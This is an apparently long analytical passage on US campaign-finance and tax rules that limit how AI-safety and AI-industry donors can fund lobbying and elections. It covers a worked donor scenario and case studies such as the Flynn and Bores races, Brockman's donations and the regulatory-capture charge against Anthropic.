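Most charities can choose a formula that sets how much they may spend on lobbying. It allows 20 percent of the first $500,000 they spend in a year, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest. The allowance is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. A charity can spend at most a quarter of its allowance on asking the public to contact legislators.

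The formula counts attempts to influence legislation, including ballot measures, but not attempts to influence government departments. A charity could therefore have pressed the Commerce Department to tighten its chip rules after the Megaspeed story without using any of its allowance.

A private foundation, which usually gets its money from one family or company, has much less freedom. It pays a 20 percent tax on anything it spends on lobbying, and another 100 percent if it fails to correct the spending. It can still publish non-partisan research, and it can support a charity that lobbies as long as it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying.

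A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, which owns the money and makes grants on the donor's advice. The donor gets the tax deduction when the money goes in, which may be years before any of it comes out. The fund can't give to candidates or super PACs. It can legally give to a 501(c)(4) if the charity makes sure the money serves charitable purposes, but this takes extra paperwork and some charities refuse.

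A 501(c)(4) is the most flexible type of non-profit. A new one can start work on the day it incorporates and has 60 days to notify the tax authorities, while a new charity may wait months for approval. Election work can't be its primary activity. Tax lawyers have usually taken this to mean that election work must be less than half of its spending, although Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* says the safe share might be much lower.

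The choice of recipient also affects the tax on donated shares that have risen in value. If a donor gives such shares to a charity or a 501(c)(4), neither she nor the group normally pays tax on the gain. If she gives them to a super PAC, a party or a candidate, she is taxed as if she had sold them that day. But a 501(c)(4) that sells donated shares and then spends money on elections owes 21 percent tax on the gain, or on the election spending if that is smaller.

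### Why a capped dollar buys more

In the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, federal law requires television and radio stations to sell candidates advertising at the lowest rate they charge anyone for the same kind of slot. Super PACs pay whatever the station asks, and that price can rise steeply as groups compete for the last slots. If a super PAC pays three times as much as a candidate, for example, a $3,500 contribution to the candidate buys as much airtime as $10,500 given to the super PAC. The actual gap varies by market and week.

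The candidate also decides how to use the money. She may know from her own polling that she needs canvassers more than advertisements, but a super PAC can't learn this by discussing its plans with her. Stations must carry a federal candidate's advertisement without editing it, but they can refuse one from a super PAC.

The discount, however, doesn't cover streaming services or social media, and it doesn't help a donor who reacts to an incident months before anyone votes. A campaign also can't spend money given for the general election on the primary. In a race decided by the primary, like the one Bores lost, each supporter could therefore give only $3,500 that the campaign could use to win it.

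### What the Supreme Court changed

On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court made party committees more useful to large donors. In *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, it voted six to three to strike down the caps on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. Those caps had ranged from $65,300 to $130,600 for a House candidate and from $130,600 to about $4.07 million for a Senate candidate, depending on the state. Parties may now pay for a candidate's advertising, polling and office rent without limit. They can also share the candidate's cheaper advertising rates, according to Greenwood's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Campaign Finance Limits* (2026).

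Justice Elena Kagan's dissent calculates what this does to the cap on direct contributions. A candidate and her party can set up a joint fund, which takes one cheque from a donor and divides it up. The largest cheque for a presidential candidate's fund is:

$7,000 (candidate) + $44,300 (national party) + 50 × $10,000 (state parties) = $551,300

State parties can pass their shares to the national party, sometimes within a day. Kagan cites a report that the Alaska Republican Party received nearly $2.7 million from Donald Trump's joint fund and sent the same amount to the national committee that day. Before the ruling, the national party could spend very little of this money on the candidate's bills. Now it can pay those bills with all of the money, so a donor who can give a candidate only $7,000 directly can in effect give about 79 times as much. Kagan says the method also works for House and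 Senate candidates, though the sums are usually smaller.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh replied for the majority that a donor loses control of the money once the party has it. He relied on two remaining safeguards, public disclosure and a rule that counts any gift earmarked for a candidate towards the $3,500 cap. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Invalidates Limits On Political Party Coordinated Expenditures* explains that the Court left the cap in place and did not decide whether super PACs may coordinate with candidates.

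The ruling probably matters less to AI donors than to most large donors. Both AI networks spent most heavily in primaries, where parties often stay neutral. In a general election, a donor can't tell the party to spend her money on the candidates with the best records on AI. She may still gain some goodwill from party leaders, who help decide which bills reach a vote.

### A regulator that cannot act

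The FEC enforces the earmarking rule, but it has had too few members to do so since May 2025. The commission has six seats and needs four members to open investigations, issue fines, write rules or give formal legal advice, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). Its staff still publish spending reports, but its backlog of enforcement cases grew from 154 to 307 in a year.

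The Senate may soon restore the FEC's quorum. On 1 December a committee advanced two Republican nominees, who would join the two remaining Democrats (Greenwood 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). Any enforcement decision needs four votes, so all four members would have to agree. The FEC closed 180 cases in the year before it lost its quorum. At that rate, clearing the backlog alone would take about 20 months, and nearly a third of the backlogged cases are already close to the five-year deadline for bringing them.

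The threat of a fine was small even then. The FEC imposed about $1 million in civil penalties that year, an average of roughly $5,600 per closed case. A group spending tens of millions of dollars could treat a penalty of that size as a minor cost.

The FEC normally has 60 days to answer a request for advice, so a donor who wanted to act within 30 days couldn't have relied on an answer even if the FEC had a quorum. But the missing quorum does affect how much risk people take. Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer who now runs the Campaign Legal Center, told CBS News that the standstill had led to more "boundary-pushing". Federal prosecutors can still bring criminal charges for deliberate violations, and a complainant can sometimes sue when the FEC fails to act, so a cautious donor still has reasons to follow the rules.

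### Who cannot give at all

Companies can't contribute to federal candidates or parties. They can give to super PACs, unless they are performing or negotiating a federal contract, according to Akin Gump's *Before Contributing to a Super PAC This Election Season*. The contractor ban also covers gifts "to any person for any political purpose or use", according to the FEC's *Federal government contractors*, which seems broad enough to include a contractor's gift to a 501(c)(4) for federal election work.

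Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* notes that a contractor subject to the ban can still set up a corporate political action committee, which raises capped, voluntary contributions from people such as the company's managers and shareholders. The contractor's executives and other employees can also give their own money, but the company can't reimburse them, because federal law forbids contributing in another person's name.

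Enforcement mostly starts with complaints from outsiders. The Campaign Legal Center says the FEC does not search campaign reports for illegal contractor gifts, so watchdog groups have to find them and file complaints. Any complaint filed now joins the FEC's backlog.

Foreign nationals may not give or spend money in any federal, state or local election. The ban exempts permanent residents but covers the many AI researchers who work in the United States on temporary visas. These researchers can give to a charity, or to a 501(c)(4) for issue advocacy, but they can't help decide how a group spends its election money.

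### Anthropic's condition

Anthropic disclosed the election restriction on its first gift to Public First Action only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the contractor ban. Many reporters had assumed that the money would pay for election advertisements, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected them. Transformer argued that the mistake probably helped Public First, because the group looked like a credible rival to Leading the Future without having to spend the money.

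The contractor ban can explain only part of the condition, because it applies to federal elections. Anthropic's spokesperson at first described the restriction as covering those elections, but the condition on both gifts, as Anthropic (2026) worded it in July, also covers state and local races. Anthropic gave no reason in that statement, but it may have wanted to stay out of all candidate races or found one broad rule easier to defend.

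The restricted money can still pay for a lot of public campaigning. In one advertising campaign, Public First Action said that New Jersey needed leaders like Representative Josh Gottheimer and asked people to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Transformer notes that the tax authorities may not count this as election work, because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote. Anthropic's own condition is about influencing elections, which could be a stricter test. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's money paid for the campaign.

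A restricted gift can also raise the amount that a 501(c)(4) may spend on elections. Suppose a group has $30 million in unrestricted money and must keep election work below half of its spending. It can put just under $15 million into elections. If a company then gives it $40 million for public education, its total spending rises to $70 million, and it can put all of its original $30 million into elections, about twice as much as before, without using any of the company's money.

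### Thirty days with $10 million

Suppose a donor in California has set aside $10 million for AI policy. She has $5 million in a donor-advised fund, $4 million in listed shares that cost her almost nothing, and $1 million in cash. An AI agent disables a hospital network, and a member of Congress who faces a primary in six weeks introduces a bill in response. The donor wants to help within 30 days.

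Cash is the easiest to use. She can give the sponsor $3,500 for the primary on the first day, and the campaign can buy ads with it at the candidate rate because the primary is less than 45 days away. She can give the rest to a 501(c)(4) or a super PAC, and either can start spending it within days.

If she sells the $4 million in shares, she owes up to 37.1 percent in federal and state tax on the gain, about $1.48 million, which leaves $2.52 million for any purpose. If she gives the shares to an established 501(c)(4), the group can sell them and spend the full $4 million on lobbying. It can hire lobbyists immediately, because they have 45 days to register. The public might not learn about the lobbying until after the 30 days are over.

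The donor-advised fund is the hardest to use. The charity that runs it must check the grant, which may take a few days for a well-known recipient. If she recommends giving all $5 million to a charity that already spends $5 million a year, the gift raises that charity's lobbying allowance from $400,000 to $650,000. The rest of the gift can pay for research, expert testimony that a committee requests in writing, and attempts to influence government departments.

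| Money | Most she can put into elections | Most she can put into lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million in cash | $1 million | $1 million |
| $4 million in shares | $2.52 million after selling them | $4 million through a 501(c)(4) |
| $5 million in the donor-advised fund | Nothing | $650,000, if the charity has used none of its allowance |
| Total | $3.52 million | $5.65 million |

She can spend the cash and shares only once, so the two totals are alternatives. If her shares were locked up, as those of most Anthropic employees are for up to six months after the company's listing, she could put only $1 million into elections or $1.65 million into lobbying.

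She could have prepared for this by giving the $5 million of shares to a 501(c)(4) instead of the donor-advised fund. She would have avoided tax on the gain either way, but only the gift to the fund came with a federal deduction, worth up to $1.75 million if she had enough income to use it. Assuming she would have spent the savings from the deduction on lobbying, the 501(c)(4) would have been the better choice only if a dollar of lobbying was worth more than about $1.50 of charitable work.

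Keeping the money free for elections would have cost far more. Selling the $5 million of shares would have left her with about $3.15 million after tax and no deduction. On the same assumption, selling makes sense only if a dollar spent on elections is worth about 3.6 times as much as a dollar spent by a charity, and few donors would be confident of that before a crisis had happened.

### Whether safety donors face tighter limits

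The law is the same for both networks, but more of the safety side's money seems to be in legal vehicles that restrict how it can be spent. AI safety donors favour charities, as advocates have complained. A technology company pays for lobbying out of its ordinary revenue and can increase the budget in the week a scandal breaks. It can't deduct lobbying costs from its taxable income, but that doesn't delay the spending.

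The safety network's largest known gift also carries a condition, while Leading the Future's largest gifts went to a super PAC, which could spend all the money on elections. Many charities probably lobby less than the law allows because their managers fear losing their tax status.

Some rules do more to restrain the industry. The contractor ban keeps companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon from giving to federal super PACs while they sell to the federal government. A pro-industry 501(c)(4) faces the same limit on election work as Public First Action. Transformer makes this point about a group that said it planned to spend $100 million and is led by Taylor Budowich, Trump's former deputy chief of staff.

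The cap on direct contributions could favour the safety side most of all, because it limits every donor to the same amount, however rich they are. If each of the 598 Anthropic employees with estimated holdings of at least $100 million gave $3,500 to the same primary candidate, the campaign would have about $2.1 million to spend at the lowest advertising rates. The four people who provided nearly all of Leading the Future's money in 2025 could give that candidate's opponent $14,000 in total. Some of the 598 may be foreign nationals who can't give, and others may not want to, but the industry network has shown no comparable list of donors.

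The limits also depend on which decision a donor wants to influence. A charity can't help a candidate, but tax law doesn't limit how much it spends trying to influence the Commerce Department or the White House. If presidents and agencies make most of the urgent decisions about AI, money in a charity is less restricted than the worked case suggests. A donor who wants Congress to pass a law has more reason to regret giving the money to a charity.

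Anthropic's staff have not yet made this choice for most of their shares. If the founders put the shares they have pledged to philanthropy into private foundations, those foundations will not be able to fund lobbying directly, however AI develops.

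## The costs of being seen to spend

A donor who stays within the legal limits can still harm the cause she is paying for. Voters may turn against a candidate because of who paid for the advertisements. A politician under attack may gain attention and donations that she couldn't have attracted alone. Donors' staff or customers may object, and a cause that relies on a few rich backers may start to look like a business interest. The kind of evidence differs for each of these effects, and it is much better for some than for others.

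### A crypto billionaire in Oregon

In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a political newcomer who wanted the government to prepare for pandemics, was one of seven prominent Democrats seeking the nomination in Oregon's new 6th congressional district. His main backer was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX, who had never met him, according to Puck's *Inside S.B.F.’s $12 Million Long Shot*. Bankman-Fried's super PAC, Protect Our Future, spent $11.4 million on Flynn. That was a record for one committee supporting a candidate in a House primary, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022).

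Flynn lost badly to Andrea Salinas, a state representative. She led 41 percent to 19 in early returns, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022). A week later, the paper's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) put all spending on Flynn's behalf at $14 million, or more than $1,200 a vote. That is at least four times the price per vote Neyman later assumed for New York.

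The newspaper blamed Flynn's campaign, because he had never campaigned in any traditional sense. Others blamed the donor. OPB's *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district* (2022) reported that almost everyone was wondering why a crypto billionaire cared so much about Flynn. Opponents alleged improper contact between the campaign and the super PAC. Both denied it, and the super PAC said it aimed to avoid repeating past pandemic failures, according to Michigan Public (2022). A voter who didn't know about Bankman-Fried's interest in pandemics could easily have assumed that he wanted a vote on crypto.

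The result alone doesn't establish that the money hurt Flynn. If he would have won 3 percent without it, the $14 million gained him 16 points, at nearly $900,000 each. If he would have won 25 percent, it lowered his share by six points. The first seems more likely, since few voters knew him before the advertisements began. Oregon is therefore better evidence that extra money stops helping than that it does harm. A commenter in *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon*, a discussion among Flynn's supporters, also warned against drawing lessons from "one highly uncertain datapoint".

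The evidence that the spending energised the other side is clearer. Days before the vote, Protect Our Future spent $813,000 on an advertisement against Salinas, its first attack in any of the six races it had entered, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto Billionaire’s Super PAC Goes Negative in Final Days* (2022). One of her supporters later wrote, in *To those who contributed to Carrick Flynn in Oregon CD-6*, that her side had to "dig deeply in their pockets" to respond. Salinas then faced a close general election against a Republican who was partly funding his own campaign.

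Voters also didn't know where some of the money came from. Justice Unites Us, a super PAC that said its mission was to support Asian Americans in politics, spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white, and didn't have to disclose its donor, Protect Our Future, until after the primary. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The best-known political campaign for pandemic preparedness had depended on him, though the cause had nothing to do with the fraud.

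### When an attack helps its target

The closest parallel in AI politics is Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores. He wasn't close to being the front-runner when the network named him as its first target in November 2025, and the attack gave his campaign "a nice boost", according to Weigel (2025) in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favours AI safety rules, said that Bores had been polling in single digits and that the backlash "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

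Calvin has a stake in that explanation, and a candidate's support normally rises as voters learn who he is. Public First spent more on advertising than Leading the Future did, and that advertising must account for some of the gain too. The November report is cleaner evidence because it came before most of Public First's advertising, although Weigel gives no polling to show how large the boost was. In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, published the day before Bores lost, Piper (2026) argued that the crypto industry's method doesn't work for AI.

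One attack advertisement also gave Bores an easy reply. It criticised him for working at Palantir, a data company whose software US immigration officers use. But Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, had helped to launch Leading the Future (Wright, 2026, *How Palantir and AI money is shaping the midterms*). Bores said that he had left Palantir over the immigration contract and that the people attacking him had profited from it.

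Other candidates made AI money a campaign issue. Doug Fiefia spent months criticising AI super PACs and technology "oligarchs" before winning his race for the Utah state senate. On the same night, Karianne Lisonbee lost to Utah Representative Blake Moore after trying to make his position on a huge data centre the main issue. Opposing the industry doesn't seem dangerous for a candidate, as Axios concluded, but it doesn't guarantee a win.

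### Staff, customers and donors who left

Greg Brockman had reason to care how OpenAI's staff saw his donations. He and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future and planned to give another $25 million. They also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. OpenAI said the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future was personal and that OpenAI didn't direct the group, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*.

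Some OpenAI employees were still dissatisfied. In internal messages published by Semafor, they warned that the super PAC was damaging the company's reputation and could drive skilled people to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's Arabic summary, *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026). Seven employees then gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance (Fearn, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, 2026).

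According to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026), Brockman told staff in June that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more. This became public only on 30 September. He probably sent the message before 23 June, the date of the New York primary, although NDTV Profit places the staff's anger after the primary. He sent it ten days after OpenAI published a statement distancing itself from the super PAC, and Lovely reports that the chief strategy officer showed staff a draft of the statement on 1 June.

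The second gift was also overdue by then, since Leading the Future had told the *New York Times* to expect it by the end of March. If those dates are right, staff were objecting to the spending itself, whatever the result of the race.

A $25 million gift equals 0.002 percent of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation. Losing a few senior researchers to a competitor could easily cost the company more, so Brockman had a good financial reason to stop giving even if he thought the advertising worked. An investment firm is less exposed to that risk, and Andreessen Horowitz has now given Leading the Future $50 million, according to Stan. As donors with more to lose withdraw, the super PAC depends more on investors who have less reason to worry about its reputation.

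Customers objected as well, but the effect on OpenAI's business is unclear. Organisers of QuitGPT, a campaign that urges people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, claimed more than 2.5 million participants by early March 2026, according to Everything-PR. OpenAI has not published cancellation figures that would confirm or contradict this. The same organisers then formed a coalition of more than 50 groups to ask politicians to refuse support from Leading the Future, according to Bleeding the Future's *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections*.

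A politician can't stop a super PAC from buying advertisements, but she can disown them. If she pledges to do so and doesn't, her opponents can quote the pledge. Representative Greg Casar, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said progressives had worked to make the network "as toxic as AIPAC", according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. He treated Brockman's withdrawal as proof that the pressure was working.

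Ron Conway's departure probably had more to do with party loyalty. In August 2024 he broke with Fairshake after it said it would support the Republican running against Senator Sherrod Brown, according to *Tech billionaire Ron Conway blindsided by crypto allies* (Gerut, 2024). In September 2026 Leading the Future announced its $2 million campaign for Republican Senate candidates, and Conway cut ties about a month later. He then began an effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats, NDTV Profit reports. His $500,000 was easy to replace, but Leading the Future had no other named Democratic donor to support its claim to work with both parties.

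Meta withdrew more than either of them. Its political committees returned $25 million of the $65 million it gave them, most of it in July and August, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" without explaining further. They came as anger about data centres grew, though Meta may simply have had money left over after the state primaries. Together, the Brockmans and Meta kept or took back about $50 million, nearly as much as Leading the Future spent on the midterms.

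### The retreat from general elections

*How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that the two AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and, by late October, about $8.5 million on the general election. The article compares federal filings with independent ratings of each race and finds that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. If that share applies to the two networks' combined total, they spent about $3 million on those races. The count excludes the last week of the campaign.

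Leading the Future's network reported $34 million in cash, more than four times the $7.4 million it had spent on the general election by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said the companies had underestimated how much people hate the data-centre boom.

The network may have cut back in the autumn simply because advertising tends to persuade more people in primaries. But Fairshake's Republican committee alone spent more than $70 million on general-election races in 2026, and it had access to the same research. The crypto industry didn't face the public anger that AI did, so this comparison gives some support to Claypool.

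If the network totals are comparable, subtracting Leading the Future's $7.4 million from the combined $8.5 million leaves about $1.1 million for Public First, down from $23.3 million in the primaries. Fear of voters can't easily explain such a sharp drop, because Public First's position was popular. Part of the explanation is that it gave money to other groups, which direct-spending totals don't include. It may also have worried that voters would object to AI money from any source.

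AI donors stayed in politics after leaving contested races. Most of Leading the Future's general-election money went to safe seats, where Sledge suggested that a few friendly lawmakers may be enough to help stop a law. AI executives who met Trump in late September had given a total of more than $220 million to his super PAC and other projects connected to him, according to a Public Citizen analysis cited by Common Dreams. Donors who are embarrassed by a television campaign can spend in ways that fewer voters will notice.

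### The charge against Anthropic

Public First has a similar reputation problem, even though it supports rules that most voters want. When it put $3 million behind Scott Wiener, San Francisco's local press ran the headline *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026). Someone who read only the headline could reasonably have assumed that Wiener was the industry's candidate.

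Anthropic provided half of the money Public First Action says it has raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Keeping many of the other donors secret may protect them from the kind of pressure Brockman has faced, but it makes it harder for Public First to prove that it isn't mainly a vehicle for one company.

In The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, a spokesperson for Public First Action said the debate was too important to "let a few billionaires decide". The group's named supporters include Anthropic's chief executive, who is also a billionaire.

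The best-known accusation of self-interest came in October 2025, when David Sacks, then Trump's White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic was using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit itself. He blamed the company for a wave of state AI laws that he said was hurting startups. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic sold its models to many startups and had no reason to damage them. He also pointed out that Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53 and supported its exemption for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

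That is a good answer about startups, but it doesn't settle whether the rules favour Anthropic over other large developers. Suppose a transparency law costs Anthropic $5 million a year, because it already publishes safety plans, and costs a less prepared competitor $20 million. Anthropic would lose money but gain on its competitor. However, the $15 million difference is about three hours of revenue at Anthropic's May rate of $47 billion a year, so it would be a weak reason to give $40 million to a political group.

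A stricter law could affect competition much more. If the government required a licence to train advanced models, companies that already had the staff and regulators' trust would have a real advantage. The accusation is weak against the disclosure rules that Anthropic has supported so far, but it would deserve more attention if the company started campaigning for licences.

The accusation can do damage even if it is wrong. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's involvement in AI legislation. Safety groups with no connection to the company have to work against the opposition it provoked. Their opponents can also describe any proposal Anthropic endorses as a commercial plan, without discussing what it would do.

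### Whether viewers care who paid

Experiments can separate the effect of an advertisement from the effect of knowing who funded it. *Assessing Accountability in a Post-Citizens United Era* (Brooks and Murov, 2012) compared attack advertisements from candidates with those from independent groups that viewers didn't recognise. The unknown groups' attacks worked better overall because they caused less backlash against the candidate they were meant to help. Viewers could blame a candidate for a nasty advertisement but had nobody obvious to blame when the sponsor was a group with a bland name.

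Naming the donors weakens this protection. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Dowling and Wichowsky found that people became more supportive of the attacked candidate after seeing who had funded the group behind the attack. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Ridout, Franz and Fowler found that an unknown group's advertisement was more persuasive than a candidate's, but that information about the group's donors reduced that advantage.

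Participants in these studies received the information as part of the experiment, but most voters never look up a super PAC. Suppose an attack lowers its target's support by 4 points among viewers who don't know who paid for it and by 2 points among those who do. If 10 percent of viewers know, the average effect is 3.8 points, and the funder's unpopularity hardly matters. If 60 percent know, the average effect is 2.8 points.

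Leading the Future's advertisements in Texas were probably closer to the first case, and the Bores race, which got national coverage, to the second. An opponent can move a race from the first case to the second only by spending money to tell voters about the donors, which leaves her less for her own message.

None of these experiments used an AI company as the donor, and the three studies came out long before AI became a campaign issue. The effect could be larger now for Leading the Future. Viewers of Public First's advertisements might distrust any AI company's money, or they might be impressed that a developer wants stricter rules for itself. An inexpensive survey experiment could test this by showing people the same advertisement with different funders.

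### The cost of staying out

Legislators notice when nobody answers a threat. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the industry's network had tried to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether, according to Daily Caller News Foundation. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News in the summer that the industry's spending was "absolutely working" and would pay off in the new Congress. If they are right, a safety donor who stays out to protect the movement's reputation leaves its allies to face the industry's spending without help.

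Colin McGlynn, who works on AI policy at Demand Progress Action, told The New Republic that he would prefer that none of these super PACs existed. But since the Supreme Court is unlikely to allow strict limits, he would rather have some money on the side of regulation.

The threat to most legislators is smaller than it looks. At $8 million a race, the $54 million that Leading the Future spent on the midterms would have paid for fewer than seven campaigns like the one against Bores. Hundreds of state and federal legislators have sponsored AI bills, and the network can spend that much against only a handful of them. Cosponsors have little to fear, so the spending mainly deters lead sponsors of important bills, whom advocates find hardest to replace.

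Legislators who write AI bills have some reason to feel safer after 2026. Lasher, who beat Bores, had himself cosponsored New York's AI law, and Calvin noticed that Leading the Future didn't celebrate Bores's defeat. Alex Jacquez of the progressive Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. But nobody can count the legislators who privately decided not to write a bill.

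Public First could also counter the industry's spending with money that is harder to attack. The OpenAI employees who donated to Guardrails Alliance gave about $31,000 each on average, and the gifts made news because the donors seemed to be acting against their own financial interests. Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* reports that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, spent $6.5 million supporting candidates who wanted more regulation. That is about a tenth of what Public First says it spent, so for now safety groups need Anthropic's money to match the industry's budget.
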